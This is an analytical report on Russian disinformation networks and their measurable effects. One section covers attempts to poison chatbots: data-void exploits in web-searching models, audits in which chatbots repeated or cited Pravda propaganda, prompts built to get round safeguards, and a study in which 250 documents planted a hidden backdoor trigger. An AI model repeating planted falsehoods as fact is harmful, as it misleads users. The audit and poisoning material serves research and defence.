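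Motives other than feeding chatbots would produce the same websites. The American Sunlight Project lists two, and thinks all three could apply at once. The operators may want people to encounter the same claim repeatedly, or to see it in several apparently independent places, since repetition makes a claim more believable. Another possibility is that a contractor paid by volume built many poor websites without caring much who read them. The timing is also ambiguous. The project dates the pravda sites to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, but the same operators were already running copy-and-paste sites for Ukrainian cities in 2022.

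DFRLab now calls it almost certain that the Pravda network is intended to influence chatbots' answers, which is more than the public evidence supports. Direct proof would be a contract, a brief to TigerWeb's programmers, or a progress report to a client that stated this goal. Leaks have exposed documents of this kind from the Social Design Agency, but investigators of the Pravda network have published nothing comparable.

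### Training data and retrieval

An article can get into a chatbot's answer in two ways. It can be part of the training data, the text an LLM learns from before its release, or the chatbot can find it through retrieval, a web search it runs when it answers a question.

Spreading propaganda to chatbots through their training data is slow and unreliable. A crawler has to save the page, and the developer has to keep it after filtering out duplicates and junk. This filtering works against the Pravda network, which consists of duplicates. The remaining text must then be common enough, relative to everything else on the subject, to affect what the model learns. Any effect appears only when the developer releases a new model.

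When a chatbot searches the web to answer a question, a propagandist only needs a page that ranks near the top of the results. This is easiest in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that a search returns unreliable ones. In 2023, VIGINUM saw the network benefit from such gaps in ordinary search. The French Pravda site ranked first on Google for "leader palestine syndicate", though it was not among the first results for "France Ukraine". *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) reports that a single attacker-controlled web page can be enough to sway a chatbot's answer.

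*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives an example from the war. After a Russian strike on Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Online, the name had previously referred to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so a search for it found little besides the Russian story, and several chatbots repeated that story as fact.

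Retrieval is also easier to fix, because a company can block a website immediately, whereas removing something a model has already learned may require retraining it. But Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, points out that blocking has limits, because the network keeps adding addresses and its stories all exist elsewhere. When NewsGuard repeated its tests in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but were repeating Russian claims from other unreliable sources. Links on respectable sites are another way for the network's content to reach chatbots. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* reports more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, about half of them in the Russian edition.

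### What the 2025 audits counted

Three audits in 2025 produced very different figures. NewsGuard published the first in March, testing chatbots on claims that the network had spread, including some that Storm-1516 had invented. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) describes a smaller test run in April in direct response to it. In October, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reported a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation.

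| Audit | Chatbots | Test | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 | 15 false claims, each put in 3 ways (450 answers) | Answers repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 13 prompts, from 2 cities, 4 times each (416 answers) | Answers confirming the claim | 5% |
| | | | Answers citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 4 | 5 topics, 3 question styles, 5 languages (300 answers) | Answers citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |

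Much of the variation between the studies' results comes from differences in their questions. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone trying to produce propaganda, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Another third assumed that the false claim was true. For instance, NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots explained his supposed reasons. Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's prompts, five about obscure details in Pravda articles and three about claims that the press had widely debunked. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked about broad subjects such as peace talks and conscription. Chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to its neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support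 for a pro-Russian view.

The coding also differed. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as false even when they flagged the claim as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, such answers are debunks, which made up 48% of the total, but an answer that repeats the claim and only urges caution counts as false. Their objection that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts is stronger.

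The 18% figure includes citations of RT, Russian ministries and sites tied to the intelligence services, whether or not the answer contained anything untrue. Only two of the links came from the Pravda network.

The results are closer if one compares only citations of the network. NewsGuard found them in 56 of 450 answers, or 12%, Alyukov and colleagues in 34 of 416, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in at most two of 300. NewsGuard's headline figure of 33% is weaker evidence about the network than it seems. It counts 151 false answers, and at least 95 of those contained no link to a Pravda site, though two of the ten chatbots never cited sources. Since the network only copies material from other sources, a chatbot can repeat one of its stories after finding it somewhere else.

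Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, not grooming, explained their results. All 34 citations came in answers to the narrow questions, and only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of question. This is a fair argument that the network has not changed what chatbots say about subjects the press covers well. It is less convincing as evidence that there is no manipulation, because filling a data void on purpose is a form of grooming, and the researchers accept that someone can create a void artificially. Their test was also small, with 13 English prompts on a single day, and nearly all the citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot.

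The researchers in all three audits wrote or chose the questions, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda in a chatbot. None of the audits tested whether people believed the answers.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject. On 10 March 2025, four days after its report, it launched a service that supplies AI companies with data on foreign influence operations. Sadeghi defends the work by saying that the prompts imitate real uses, that analysts check the answers by hand, and that companies need a record of false claims as well as a list of bad websites. She also reports results that do not help sell the service. When asked about the massacre in Bucha, all the leading chatbots except China's DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia. The financial interest is a reason to look closely at the headline numbers, but it does not invalidate the examples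 of false answers.

### Tests in 2026

NewsGuard's next much-quoted test was of Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, which had done best in NewsGuard's earlier audits. For *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) put ten recent Russian falsehoods to the free version in late April. Claude repeated them in response to 3 of 20 ordinary prompts and 2 of 10 malign ones. In one answer it confirmed the false claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying in the river Tisza while fleeing conscription, and cited a Slovak-themed Pravda site. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths on all the country's borders in four years.

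The numbers are too small to establish the sharp deterioration that the audit describes. Three errors in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 38%. Claude gave false information in 3 of 45 answers of all types in May 2025 and in 5 of 30 this time, a difference that chance could easily produce. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a nonprofit that audits algorithms, suggested to NewsGuard that exposing the network may be helping it. Articles that warn about the sites often link to them, and search engines treat links as a sign of importance.

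The most useful comparison came in July, because it also tested search engines, which people would otherwise use. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six popular chatbots and four search engines. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the falsehood was true. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, they all rejected the premise.

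NPR then counted a chatbot as an outright failure if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine as one if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than both, with large differences between companies. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions in normal use. That is probably true, and it would make the failures rarer in practice. NPR's test included no malign prompts, so a direct comparison with NewsGuard's 33% can't show progress since 2025. The test also combined propaganda from three countries and used only English.

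Other tests were less reassuring. In July the British think tank Demos tested chatbots on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the founder of the Wagner mercenaries set up. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers from five models treated the material as credible or part of a legitimate debate, while 52% rejected it. One model cited the group's article as evidence that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat. OpenAI replied that the model was available only to developers and had since been retired. The foundation is not part of the Pravda network, so blocking every Pravda site would not have changed the result.

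Language may matter more than these mostly English tests can show. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Finnish, Gaelic and the Scandinavian languages, where less reliable text competes with them. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four freely downloadable models built on the same base. When questioned in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian war narratives least, and the one adapted for Russian users resisted them most.

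### What has entered the training data

The evidence on training data is thinner. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training data. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a small share, since each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion pages. DFRLab expects the effect to be concentrated in subjects of interest to Russian foreign policy, and greater in languages with less text.

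To test whether a model had memorised such material, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening of a known article to continue. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same method failed with RRN, the news site linked to Doppelganger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab could not run a proper test on Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

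The test shows that Russian state media entered one model's training data, and that being in the archive does not guarantee that other material will be included. It doesn't show that Pravda articles have altered any model. Even if a model can reproduce an article from its first lines, a finished chatbot would not necessarily present the article's claims as true.

DFRLab also cites an October 2025 study by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise even a large model. The documents planted a hidden trigger that made the models produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The phrase had no other meaning to override, but a false claim about Ukraine has to compete with everything else the model has read about the war, so the figure of 250 does not apply to political beliefs.

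Openly published state media may do more than a covert network to feed propaganda to chatbots. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from a large collection of web text built for training LLMs. In some languages with little online text, these articles made up a substantial share of the collection, up to 17.8% for Uyghur.

Developers can remove such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde excluded websites under EU sanctions, and it counts the Pravda network among them. It then sorted the remaining Russian-language text by topic and dropped groups of documents about war, geopolitics, history and LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. Tilde reasoned that Russian law punishes dissent on some of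 these subjects, so the surviving text is one-sided. The developers concede that the filter may also have removed genuine public discussion, and they have not formally tested whether the model still repeats Russian propaganda.

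## Whether Ukrainian or Western will changed, and why

By December 2026 the ground war had almost stopped moving. Russia made small gains in 2024 and 2025 but stalled in 2026 (Masters, *Here's How Much Aid the United States Has Sent Ukraine*, Council on Foreign Relations). The air war has grown worse. In one attack on the night of 7 November, Russia fired at least 36 ballistic missiles and Ukraine stopped four of them (Navot, *החזית קפואה, המלחמה בוערת*, 2026). American-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough, and on 4 December there was still no date for another round (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). Zelensky has offered to stop the fighting along the present front line, which he calls a "very big compromise" in an interview (quoted in Meduza, *Zelensky says Ukraine is ready for a ceasefire along the front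 line*, 2026).

In 2022 most Ukrainians wanted to fight until victory, and the United States was Ukraine's largest supplier of weapons. Neither is true now. Moscow wanted both changes, but that does not show its fakes caused them.

### What Ukrainians have told pollsters

Gallup has asked Ukrainians every year whether to fight on until victory or negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) asks people to choose between two statements. As reproduced by Interfax-Ukraine, one says that Ukraine may give up some territory to get peace and keep its independence, and the other says that it should not give up any territory under any circumstances.

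| Year | Fight until victory (Gallup) | Negotiate soon (Gallup) | Approve of Zelensky (Gallup) | No territory under any circumstances (KIIS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 73% | 22% | 84% | 82% (May) |
| 2023 | 63% | 27% | 81% | 74% (December) |
| 2024 | 38% | 52% | 60% | 58% (October) |
| 2025 | 24% | 69% | 67% | 54% (autumn) |
| 2026 | 24% | 66% | – | 53% (turn of the year) |

The fall was large but had mostly ended by 2025. Gallup's *Ukrainians Sour on U.S. Leadership* (2026) describes Ukrainian attitudes to the war as stable for the first time since the invasion.

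Support for talks does not imply acceptance of Russia's terms. In the latest KIIS survey, which ran from 21 November to 2 December 2026, 61% of respondents called it unacceptable to hand over the rest of the Donbas in return for Western security guarantees, and 33% would agree. KIIS randomly assigned other respondents a different version of the deal. 75% refused if Ukraine had to withdraw first and the American guarantees were limited, compared with 51% if Western troops deployed first with a duty to repel a new attack. *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (Grushetskyi, 2026) reports a margin of error of 7 points for each version, so the 24-point gap between these two alternatives is far too wide to be due to chance. The gap is also nearly as large as the whole drop in KIIS's territorial series since 2022.

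This is a reason to be wary of any single alarming number. A poll by another company, Active Group, found 51.7% of respondents open to a territorial compromise that would end the war, but the question named no cities or terms (The Moscow Times' Russian service, *Половина украинцев заявила социологам о готовности уступить территории ради мира*, 2026).

KIIS also asks how much longer people are ready to endure the war. The share answering "as long as necessary" was 54% in March 2025 and 65% in January 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainians grow skeptical about swift end to war, determined to fight on* (2026). In April it was below half in every region except the city of Kyiv. It recovered to 61% in the summer and 62–63% in October, then dropped to 55% in the latest wave. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in "hard to say", from 11–13% to 18%, rather than by more people wanting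 to stop soon.

All of these surveys leave out people in occupied territory, and KIIS also leaves out those who have moved abroad since the invasion. Some respondents may also hesitate to give an unpatriotic answer to a stranger on the telephone in wartime. This reluctance would affect the percentages in each survey more than the trend across surveys, unless it has changed over time.

### What else could have lowered morale

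The decline was steepest in the first months of 2024. The share of respondents in KIIS polls who rejected any territorial concession fell from 74% in December 2023 to 55% in May 2024. During those months, Congress was holding up American aid, Ukrainian artillery was short of shells, Avdiivka fell, and Zelensky signed a law lowering the conscription age from 27 to 25. Any of these events gave people a reason to reconsider what they would sacrifice for victory, even if they had seen no fabricated content.

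Losses have kept rising. In February 2026 Zelensky put Ukraine's military dead at 55,000, and outside estimates reach about twice that. Conscription is another grievance. bne IntelliNews' *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds* reports that the low point in willingness in spring 2026 coincided with an anti-conscription riot in Lviv. Grushetskyi suggests that the latest dip reflects Russian attacks on civilians, political events at home and abroad, and the start of winter and its power cuts.

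Hardship doesn't lower morale in any simple way, though. January's 65% came during severe cold and massive air attacks, as OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* points out. In October 2026 76% of Ukrainians told KIIS that the country should keep up armed resistance even if Russia cut off light, heat and sewage, according to Grushetskyi's October release. American pressure hasn't had a simple effect either. Mukhina (2026), in *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas*, describes readiness to endure as rising to 62% while Washington eased sanctions on Russia and cut intelligence to Ukraine. (The Pentagon denies that its policy on intelligence changed.)

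Trust in Zelensky has risen and fallen with public events. KIIS put it at 52% in December 2024, 74% the next spring, after Donald Trump had quarrelled with him on camera in the White House, and 59% that autumn. Trust fell by about 10 points after investigators exposed a corruption scheme in the energy sector in November 2025, and then peace negotiations rallied people behind him again, according to RBC-Ukraine's *New poll shows how Ukrainians' trust in Zelenskyy changes* (2026). Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy trusted by over 60% of Ukrainians* (2025) gives 49% for late November and 63% for the first half of December, though with only 547 respondents across the two periods. In October 2026 the figure was 62%.

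A real scandal moved opinion within weeks. Russian operators have spent years inventing scandals about the same man, but their effect on opinion is much harder to find. The fakes draw on an older belief that has barely changed. Gallup's *4 Charts Show Ukrainians' Shifting Views of Their Leadership* (2025) reports that 85% of Ukrainians thought corruption was widespread in their government in 2025, compared with an average of 84% from 2007 to 2024.

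The AI videos of weeping and surrendering soldiers spread in the autumn of 2025. If they had badly damaged morale at home, the share of Ukrainians ready to endure the war should have dropped that winter. Instead, it reached 62% in December polling and 65% in January. The videos could still have had a small effect that fell within the margin of error or was masked by the rally around the peace talks.

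### Opinion and aid in the West

American support split along party lines early. The share of Republicans who told the Pew Research Center that the United States was giving Ukraine too much help rose from 9% in March 2022 to 44% in June 2023 and 48% that December. Most of the rise therefore came before Storm-1516 began publishing, and while Doppelganger was concentrating on Europe. Later, the share of Americans who told Gallup that their country was doing too little to help Ukraine rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% in March 2025, after Trump turned on Zelensky and suspended aid.

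Europeans have changed less. In Eurobarometer, the EU's survey, about two thirds of EU citizens supported paying for weapons for Ukraine in 2022, and about six in ten did from late 2023 into 2025. These averages can hide larger changes in individual countries. In Poland, trust in Zelensky fell from 86% in July 2022 to 49% in February 2026 (CBOS, 2026). Doppelganger advertised in Poland, but over the same years Polish farmers also blockaded the border against Ukrainian grain, and the two governments argued over massacres during the Second World War.

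Aid totals show what governments decided. The Kiel Institute, a German economics institute, tracks the aid that donors have delivered or earmarked in its Ukraine Support Tracker. American military aid fell 98%, from an average of EUR 17.3 billion a year in 2022–2024 to EUR 0.4 billion in 2025, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *Germany triples, Britain doubles* (2026). European military aid in 2025 was 67% above its 2022–2024 average, so total military aid was only 13% lower, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026). In 2026 the EU began paying out a EUR 90 billion loan, and military aid in the first half of the year nearly matched the 2025 level. Financial and humanitarian aid was 41% below its 2025 level, and Europe still depends on American weapons such as Patriot, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026).

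These dates cannot show whether propaganda changed support. The campaigns have run continuously since 2022, so they coincide with every rise and fall. Inflation, the failed counteroffensive of 2023 and a change of president could also have affected support during that period. Falling support can also attract propaganda, because operators look for audiences that are already tiring of the war and write for them. Comparing countries helps a little. Germany was among the Social Design Agency's main targets, yet it roughly tripled its military aid in 2025. It might have given more without the Doppelganger campaign, but the increase is evidence against the claim that the campaign broke German support.

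### The yachts and the aid bill

The fake most likely to have influenced a decision is the story that Zelensky's associates bought two yachts for $75 million with American aid. It appeared in late November 2023 in a video on an obscure YouTube channel, with supposed sale documents. DC Weekly, the AI-assisted fake newspaper, turned it into an article. Both yachts, Lucky Me and My Legacy, were still for sale. Investigators at Clemson University traced how the story spread. Most researchers attribute it to Storm-1516, though The Insider attributes it to Doppelganger.

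The yacht story reached Congress within days. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene shared it, and Senator J. D. Vance asked on Steve Bannon's programme whether Americans should cut Social Security so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. The timing suited Moscow, because Congress was considering a request for about $61 billion for Ukraine.

People usually cite Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who supported the aid, as evidence that the yacht story had an effect. After senators met Zelensky behind closed doors on 12 December, Tillis told CNN that corruption had come up because some had argued against aid on the ground that "people will buy yachts with the money", and that Zelensky had "disabused people of those notions". Some retellings have Tillis saying that the story turned colleagues against the bill, but he named no senator who had believed it and no vote that had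 changed. His remark is good evidence that an invented claim, or at least its central image, had entered a discussion among lawmakers, and similar evidence exists for few other influence operations.

The yacht story does not appear to explain the votes. On 6 December the Senate failed, by 49 to 51, to open debate on the package. Every Republican who voted was against, and the party's stated reason was that it wanted stricter rules at the Mexican border first. Tillis, who had dismissed the yacht story, voted the same way as colleagues who may have believed it. In February 2024 the Senate passed a version without the border measures by 70 to 29. Speaker Mike Johnson held it back in the House until 20 April, when the Ukraine bill passed by 311 to 112, and President Biden signed it four days later. Greene and Vance opposed it, as they had opposed aid to Ukraine long before the yacht story appeared.

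No vote in Congress is known to have changed because of DC Weekly's yacht story. Whether the story helped delay aid is harder to judge, and the delay mattered because Ukraine was rationing shells. Johnson could lose only a couple of Republicans on a party-line vote, and in March Greene filed a motion to remove him. The story could have made some voters angrier about Ukrainian corruption, and that anger could have made the threat to Johnson more credible. But Republican opinion barely changed over those months (48% told Pew in December that the US was giving Ukraine "too much" support, and 49% did in April), and the dispute over the border is enough to explain the delay.

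### Elections

In Hungary's April 2026 election, Storm-1516 had a clear reason to help Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, who was obstructing EU aid to Ukraine. The operation spread fabricated stories about his challenger, Péter Magyar. Magyar's party won decisively and ended Orbán's sixteen years in office. The same month, EU members finalised the EUR 90 billion loan that Hungary had been blocking. The operation failed to keep Orbán in power, although it may have won him some votes. Even if he had won, Moscow would have deserved little of the credit, because his own party was running a much larger campaign against Ukraine and Magyar in Hungarian.

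Before Germany's election of February 2025, Storm-1516 smeared several mainstream candidates, including Friedrich Merz, who still became chancellor. The pro-Russian Alternative for Germany doubled its vote share to 20.8%, but polls had put it at about 20% for weeks before the election.

The result of the 2024 US presidential election suited the Russian operators. Storm-1516 had circulated a staged video accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. She lost, and American military aid to Ukraine then collapsed. If propaganda helped decide the election, that changed the war more than everything else it has done. In exit polls, though, only about 4% of voters named foreign policy as their most important issue. Harris lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by only some 230,000 votes combined, so nobody can rule out a very small effect that mattered, although nobody has found one.

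### Slow erosion or small effects

Those who think the campaigns matter argue that repetition can have an effect even if no single video makes a voter switch sides. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand showed in a 2018 experiment that people rated a false headline as more accurate if they had seen it before, even when it carried a warning. The increase was small, but a campaign that runs for years repeats its claims many times. They also argue that a fake needs only to give a politician who already opposes aid something concrete to say. In April 2024 Michael McCaul, a Republican committee chairman, told the news site Puck that Russian propaganda had infected a good part of his party's base, and Mike Turner, another Republican chairman, told CNN that colleagues were repeating it on the House floor. On this view, the yacht story succeeded even though the bill passed, because it made supporting Ukraine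 politically harder for Republicans.

Sceptics cite Eady and colleagues (2023), who matched survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans to what had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russia's Internet Research Agency accounts, and most of those users were committed Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Sceptics such as Thomas Rid add that exaggerating the effect of such operations helps Moscow.

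Persuasion can happen, though. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared Ukrainian districts that could and could not receive Russian television because of terrain. Reception raised the vote for pro-Russian parties in 2014, mainly where people already leaned that way, and in places it pushed pro-Western voters further away from those parties. But people chose to watch television for hours, and a clone of *Der Spiegel* reached through three redirects doesn't have an audience like that.

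The sceptical case is stronger for the public than for politicians. Eady and colleagues had no members of Congress in their sample, and an average across voters would miss a story that mattered because it reached twenty legislators. The erosion theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can say the fakes worked if support falls and are still working if it holds. They should count it as evidence against the theory if people with heavy exposure drift no further over a year or two than similar people without it. Sceptics should reconsider if a randomised trial finds a lasting difference, or if records show that a legislator changed or delayed a vote because of a fake.

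A trial could remove propaganda from people's feeds, which avoids the ethical problem of showing them lies. Researchers would install a filter on volunteers' browsers and phones and, for a randomly chosen half, silently remove posts from accounts and sites known to carry Storm-1516 stories. They would ask both groups about Ukraine every month for a year, and about their vote. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between the groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d² people, where p is the share supporting aid. With p at one half and d at 2 percentage points, n is 9,800. If only one volunteer in ten ever sees the material, a 2-point effect on those who see it averages 0.2 points across the group, and n rises to 980,000. The researchers would therefore have to recruit people who already follow the accounts that spread it.

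Even a perfect trial of this kind would miss influence through Congress. To study that, researchers could take several dozen Storm-1516 stories, including the many that failed to spread, and search speeches, newsletters and constituents' letters for the first appearance of each. Members whose staff follow the relevant influencers should pick up the claims earlier than equally hostile colleagues whose staff don't. Testing whether their votes then differ would take a separate comparison that includes voting records from before each story appeared.
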